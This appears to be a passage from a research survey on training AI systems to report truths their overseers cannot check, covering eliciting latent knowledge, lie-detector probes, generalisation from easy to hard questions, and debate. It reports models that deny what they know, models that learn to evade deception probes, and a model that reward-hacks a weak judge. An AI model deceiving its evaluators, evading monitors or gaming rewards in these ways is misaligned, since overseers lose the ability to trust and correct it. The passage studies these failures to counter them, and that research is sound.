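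For their main test, they trained 32 more pairs of models, each on a single new character. One model in each pair was built on the accurate version and the other on the inaccurate version. They measured how much each of the newly trained parts contributed to making choices and, separately, to describing them. If the same parts do both jobs, the two sets of measurements should be similar. On a scale where 0 means the two patterns are unrelated and 1 means they match exactly, the accurate models averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and looked at the effect on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

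This is good evidence that, in this setting, the accurate descriptions come at least partly from the process they describe. An advantage of the test is that people can apply it without understanding the descriptions. But the scores of the two groups overlap, so a low score for one model proves little. All the accurate models came from the later stage of training and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier stage, so the measure might reflect some other difference between the stages. The preferences were also far simpler than most things people would want a model to explain about itself.

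Introspection would not guarantee honesty either. The models that Cooney and colleagues trained could state in their written reasoning that the user was a woman, then deny in their answers that they knew the user's gender. Atkinson and colleagues could check their models' descriptions because they had chosen the hidden weights themselves. When a model describes something that nobody built into it and nobody can observe, its description can't be checked this way.

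## Can a system be trained to report truths its trainers cannot check?

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras, locks and other machinery. It considers possible plans, predicts what the cameras will show after each one, and carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and under one of them a thief might swap the diamond for a fake while the footage looks just as good. Yet the system could hardly predict that footage correctly unless something inside it represented the swap.

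*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses this example to introduce the problem of getting a system to report what it knows about latent facts, which are facts that the person asking or grading cannot observe directly. One such fact is whether the stone on the camera feed is real. More cameras would help, but a system that searches through enough plans may find one that fools every camera. The owner would do better to ask the system whether the diamond is still there, if she could train it to answer honestly.

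The obvious approach is to train the system on cases simple enough for the trainers to be sure what happened, reward right answers, and hope that it will also answer honestly in cases they cannot follow. Christiano and colleagues described two systems that could result. The "direct translator" puts into words what the system represents about the diamond. The "human simulator" outputs what it predicts a person would conclude from the footage. In the easy cases people reach the right conclusion, so both systems give the same answers and earn the same reward. After an undetectable theft, only the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone.

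Christiano and colleagues wanted a method with no plausible way of failing, so they kept searching if training might produce the human simulator. They did not claim that it would. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published their report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. The system may represent only what is at each point in space, with nothing that corresponds neatly to "the diamond".

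### A weather reporter and two referees

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically. Its main example is an AI weather reporter that receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. The trainers see the same readings, so they can check answers about the temperature and reward the correct ones, but they cannot do this for sunshine, which nobody has measured. The system may still be able to infer the sunshine from the readings, because sunshine affects them.

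Friedl and colleagues describe the weather with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has probabilities that depend on its causes. One diagram represents the real world and another represents the system's own picture of it. Let Y be the state of the sky and o the readings the system has seen. Then:

- The answer y is truthful if and only if Y = y.
- The answer y is honest if and only if P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every possible answer y′, where P is the probability in the system's own picture.

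An honest answer is therefore the system's best guess. If its picture gives sunshine a probability of 0.6 and rain and fog 0.2 each, "the sun is shining" is honest, even on a foggy day. The definition doesn't depend on how confident the system is, and it doesn't allow "I don't know" as an answer.

Friedl and colleagues use two football referees to separate two reasons why an honest answer can be false. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. When they wrongly signal offside and he follows them, he is honest but mistaken, and nobody in his position could have done better. The other has linesmen who are always right, but he thinks they took bribes, so he ignores them and gets a call wrong. He had the information he needed, but his picture of the world was inaccurate.

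Friedl and colleagues proved that if neither problem arises, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. In outline:

1. Suppose that the system's observations always settle the answer. In the real world's diagram, the true answer then has probability 1 given what the system sees.
2. Call a system robustly capable if it earns as much reward as possible however circumstances change. For example, if the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", it stops relying on the gauge.
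3. By an earlier theorem of Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, the closer a system comes to being robustly capable, the closer its picture must be to the real world's diagram.
4. At some level of capability, its picture therefore gives the true answer a probability above one half. From then on its best guess is always right.

The condition in step 1 is hard to meet. Temperature, rainfall and wind will not always determine whether the sun is shining, so the theorem may not even cover the weather reporter. The theorem also assumes that the system is right about what it observes, that its answers affect nothing except its reward, and that the best way of answering depends on circumstances. Even then, it holds only for "almost all" diagrams of this kind. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its trainers divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside the difficulty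 ARC considers central.

### When the evaluator is wrong

Trainers can reward only the answers that an evaluator judges true. This is a problem for training honesty by rewarding true answers, which might otherwise work if honest and truthful answers coincide for capable systems. In another of Friedl and colleagues' examples, the evaluator is an engineer who decides whether a system has correctly labelled programs as sound or faulty.

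Suppose the engineer always passes programs that mishandle 29 February. A system that labels these programs faulty loses reward every time, while one that predicts her verdict does not. Friedl and colleagues call such mistakes learnable, meaning that the best guess about the evaluator's verdict sometimes differs from the best guess about the truth. They proved that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable system predicts the evaluator. Such a system also has an accurate picture of the world, so some of its answers contradict that picture. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer misjudges one program in twenty for no discernible reason, the best guess about her verdict is still the truth.

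This result follows almost directly from letting her verdict determine the reward. It applies to systems that earn the maximum reward. Real training usually stops short of that, so a real system might never discover a rare mistake.

Careful trainers could try to use only cases in which the engineer is right. Suppose they train on 1,000 programs, and she judges every one correctly. Later the system labels 200 harder programs, and she misses the bugs in 40 of them. An honest reporter that is always right and a perfect predictor of her verdicts would perform as follows:

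| | Right about the program | In agreement with the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter, 1,000 training programs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Predictor, 1,000 training programs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest reporter, 200 later programs | 200 | 160 |
| Predictor, 200 later programs | 160 | 200 |

The training results don't distinguish the honest reporter from the predictor. If the engineer marks the later answers herself, she will give the reporter 80 per cent and the predictor 100 per cent.

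Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers this case. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but makes some elsewhere, and that the training is indifferent between capable systems. Training is indifferent if, for all the developers know, it could produce any system that does as well as possible on the training cases. Such training may produce a predictor of the evaluator instead of an honest system. Friedl and colleagues prove this by showing that a system whose goal everywhere is to match the evaluator does as well as possible in training, so indifferent training could produce it.

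The theorem denies that success is certain, but it gives no reason to think that failure is likely. A system trained on sums below 1,000 could in principle get all of those right and output 5 for every larger sum, but nobody expects training to produce such a system. Friedl and colleagues' abstract goes a little further than the theorem, because it rules out certainty for any training that depends only on behaviour. Such training might still favour honest systems, for instance if reporting one's own picture takes less machinery than also modelling an engineer. It would then not be indifferent, and the theorem would not apply. But nobody has shown that training does favour honest systems, and the predictor is a much more plausible result than the odd adding system, because the engineer's verdicts determined the rewards and language models learn a good deal about human judgment from their training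 text.

An audit could sometimes settle the matter. If specialists could find every bug and examined 20 of the 200 later programs at random, they would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of the 40 that the engineer got wrong. Better instruments can also make a latent fact observable, as Johann Galle's telescope did for Neptune in 1846. Where neither is possible, trainers need something other than the system's answers on cases they can check, or some reason to expect that good behaviour on those cases will carry over to the cases they cannot check.

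### Evidence from a model's internals

A theorem about behaviour does not cover training that also uses a model's activations. An honest reporter and a predictor could give the same answers but differ internally. But a probe trained on people's labels may detect only what people would judge true.

A more modest use of probes is to decide which answers deserve a closer look. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a procedure with four steps:

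1. Researchers train a probe on a fairly small set of answers that they have labelled honest or deceptive.
2. The probe examines pairs of answers to the same request, one truthful and one deceptive, and flags those that look deceptive.
3. A careful but expensive evaluator scores the flagged answers. A cheap one, whom plausible lies can fool, scores the rest.
4. Developers train the model to produce the kind of answer that scored higher.

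A model trained with a lie-detecting probe may learn to be honest or to lie in ways the probe misses. The outcome depends largely on how many lies the probe catches and how far training can move the model from its starting point.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested the procedure on models of very different sizes. They simulated evaluators who preferred an unflagged lie to the truth 73 per cent of the time, and a flagged lie only 12 per cent. With the probe set to catch 99 per cent of lies, undetected deception was 34 per cent in their smallest model and 14 per cent in their largest. The trend is encouraging, but 14 per cent is high for a detector set to miss only one lie in a hundred. A likely explanation is that the training rewards the lies that the probe misses.

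The probe also had to learn from examples like those it would later examine. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it on a different collection, it could flag too many honest answers to be practical. This is a serious limitation for latent facts, because nobody can label examples about a diamond that has vanished without trace. In their main experiment, anyone could label the answers by reading the model's instructions, which contained the truth.

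### From easy questions to hard ones

Researchers can test how well training on easy questions carries over to hard ones by using hard questions whose answers they know but withhold. In 2024 Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, got a less encouraging result. They used thousands of models' results to rank the questions in six collections by difficulty, divided each collection into ten groups, and trained seven models on one group at a time. Training helped most on questions of similar difficulty and less as the gap grew, and sometimes a model did worse than before training.

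They also found that the questions that are hard for people are often not the ones that are hard for models. Trainers can check the questions that are easy for people, but these may be an odd mix of easy and hard questions for a model. Experiments like this measure skill more than honesty, though. A model may fail a hard problem because it cannot solve it, whereas the human simulator is worrying because it fails on questions the system could have answered.

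*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a test that comes closer to that worry. It gave models examples of obviously true or false claims, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan, then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model should do well if it has picked up "true" from the examples and badly if it has picked up "sounds true". As the models trained on more text, they switched back and forth between the two patterns instead of improving steadily.

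*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual tests are too easy. In those tests, truth is normally the most prominent difference between the examples, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has a definite answer that the model can give. The researchers built tests that each lacked one of these features. None of the methods they tried did reliably well on any of these tests, whether the method trained on easy questions or used no labels at all. Combining methods helped only partly.

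Trainers can also choose examples on which a model cannot do well by predicting what an ordinary evaluator would say. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a model to take on a second, honest persona that reviews the model's own answers. The model that writes the training examples has information about which of two answers came from instructions designed to bias the answer. A reviewer who sees only the answer lacks this information, so the persona cannot do well just by simulating such a reviewer. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only with hidden information that the trainers planted. A system could learn to report information available to the author of the examples without learning to report truths that nobody knows.

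*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how good each evaluation is, then asking it to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. Training includes no ideal evaluator, so the proposal depends on the model generalising correctly beyond the best evaluator it was trained with.

### Why refuting a claim can be easier than judging it

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to improve the evaluator's judgement. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The engineer might need a week to check that a program has no bugs. If a critic tells her that it fails on 29 February, she can run it with that date and observe a fact that was previously latent.

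Something similar works for long calculations. Suppose one system claims to have reached a result in 1,024 steps, another says the result is wrong, and the judge has time to check only one step.

1. The judge asks the first system for its intermediate result after step 512.
2. The critic says whether this is already wrong. If it is, there must be a mistake in the first half, and if not, in the second half.
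3. They divide the disputed half in the same way, and continue until one step remains. This takes ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.
4. The judge checks that step.

A critic who can do the calculation will always lead the judge to a faulty step if the result is wrong. If every step is right, a dishonest critic loses because they end up attacking a correct step.

The argument works only if the judge is right about the last step and the critic can tell which half contains the mistake. A dishonest system might avoid exposure by making an argument so tangled that neither the critic nor the judge can find the flaw, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe later theories that try to deal with this. In one, the honest side needs only moderate computing power, and a liar with vastly more gains no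 advantage. They add that a safety argument for a system trained by debate also has to assume that training converges and that the system explores enough strategies. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), such theories make the judge an efficient algorithm that consults a person only a few times. If that person makes systematic mistakes, a dishonest debater may win by exploiting them. And if both debaters are copies of one model, they may share a false belief that neither will challenge.

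### Experiments with debate

Many experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer. In several early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Part of the benefit seems to have come from debaters quoting the hidden text, since the benefit shrank when judges could read the text themselves. The consultants also had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy look worse than it might have otherwise.

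Elasky and colleagues removed both features. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second model, the critic, was free to agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five combinations of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 compared with consultancy, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge, but both conditions make sense, because a judge learns little from a critic that knows no more than it does or from objections it doesn't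 check.

The clearest recent evidence about human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 507 people judged claims about ten scientific and technological subjects. About half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. In the basic debate condition, people chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

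The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, but the group started below 50 per cent, so its accuracy would probably have risen even if everyone had guessed after reading. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, the difference between 57.6 and 48.8 per cent could easily be chance. Pooled answers from several people who had read the same debate, with more weight given to the confident ones, did better, rising from 45.8 per cent correct before reading to 65.3 per cent afterwards.

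Results with model judges were mixed. When Carro and colleagues gave the models no false beliefs to start from, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that drop may be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, no better than guessing.

All these experiments test whether debate helps a judge, not what a system learns when it is trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied that training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with rewards set by a judge, a weaker Gemini model that never saw the reference answers. Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the share of right answers peaked and then fell, because the model was learning to produce wrong solutions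 that the judge accepted. Friedl and colleagues' result about learnable mistakes would lead one to expect this.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise its own solutions, and received a higher reward as a critic when the judge rejected them. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the share of right answers stayed high. That share peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 when the reference answers determined the rewards.

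Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, its criticisms kept getting longer, and the judge, which favoured long arguments, sided with it on almost every problem. The limit prevented this but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real mistake. The researchers could detect such failures because they had reference answers to compare with the judge's verdicts. A developer training a system on latent facts would see the rewards rise but have no reference answers to show whether the system's answers were getting better or worse.
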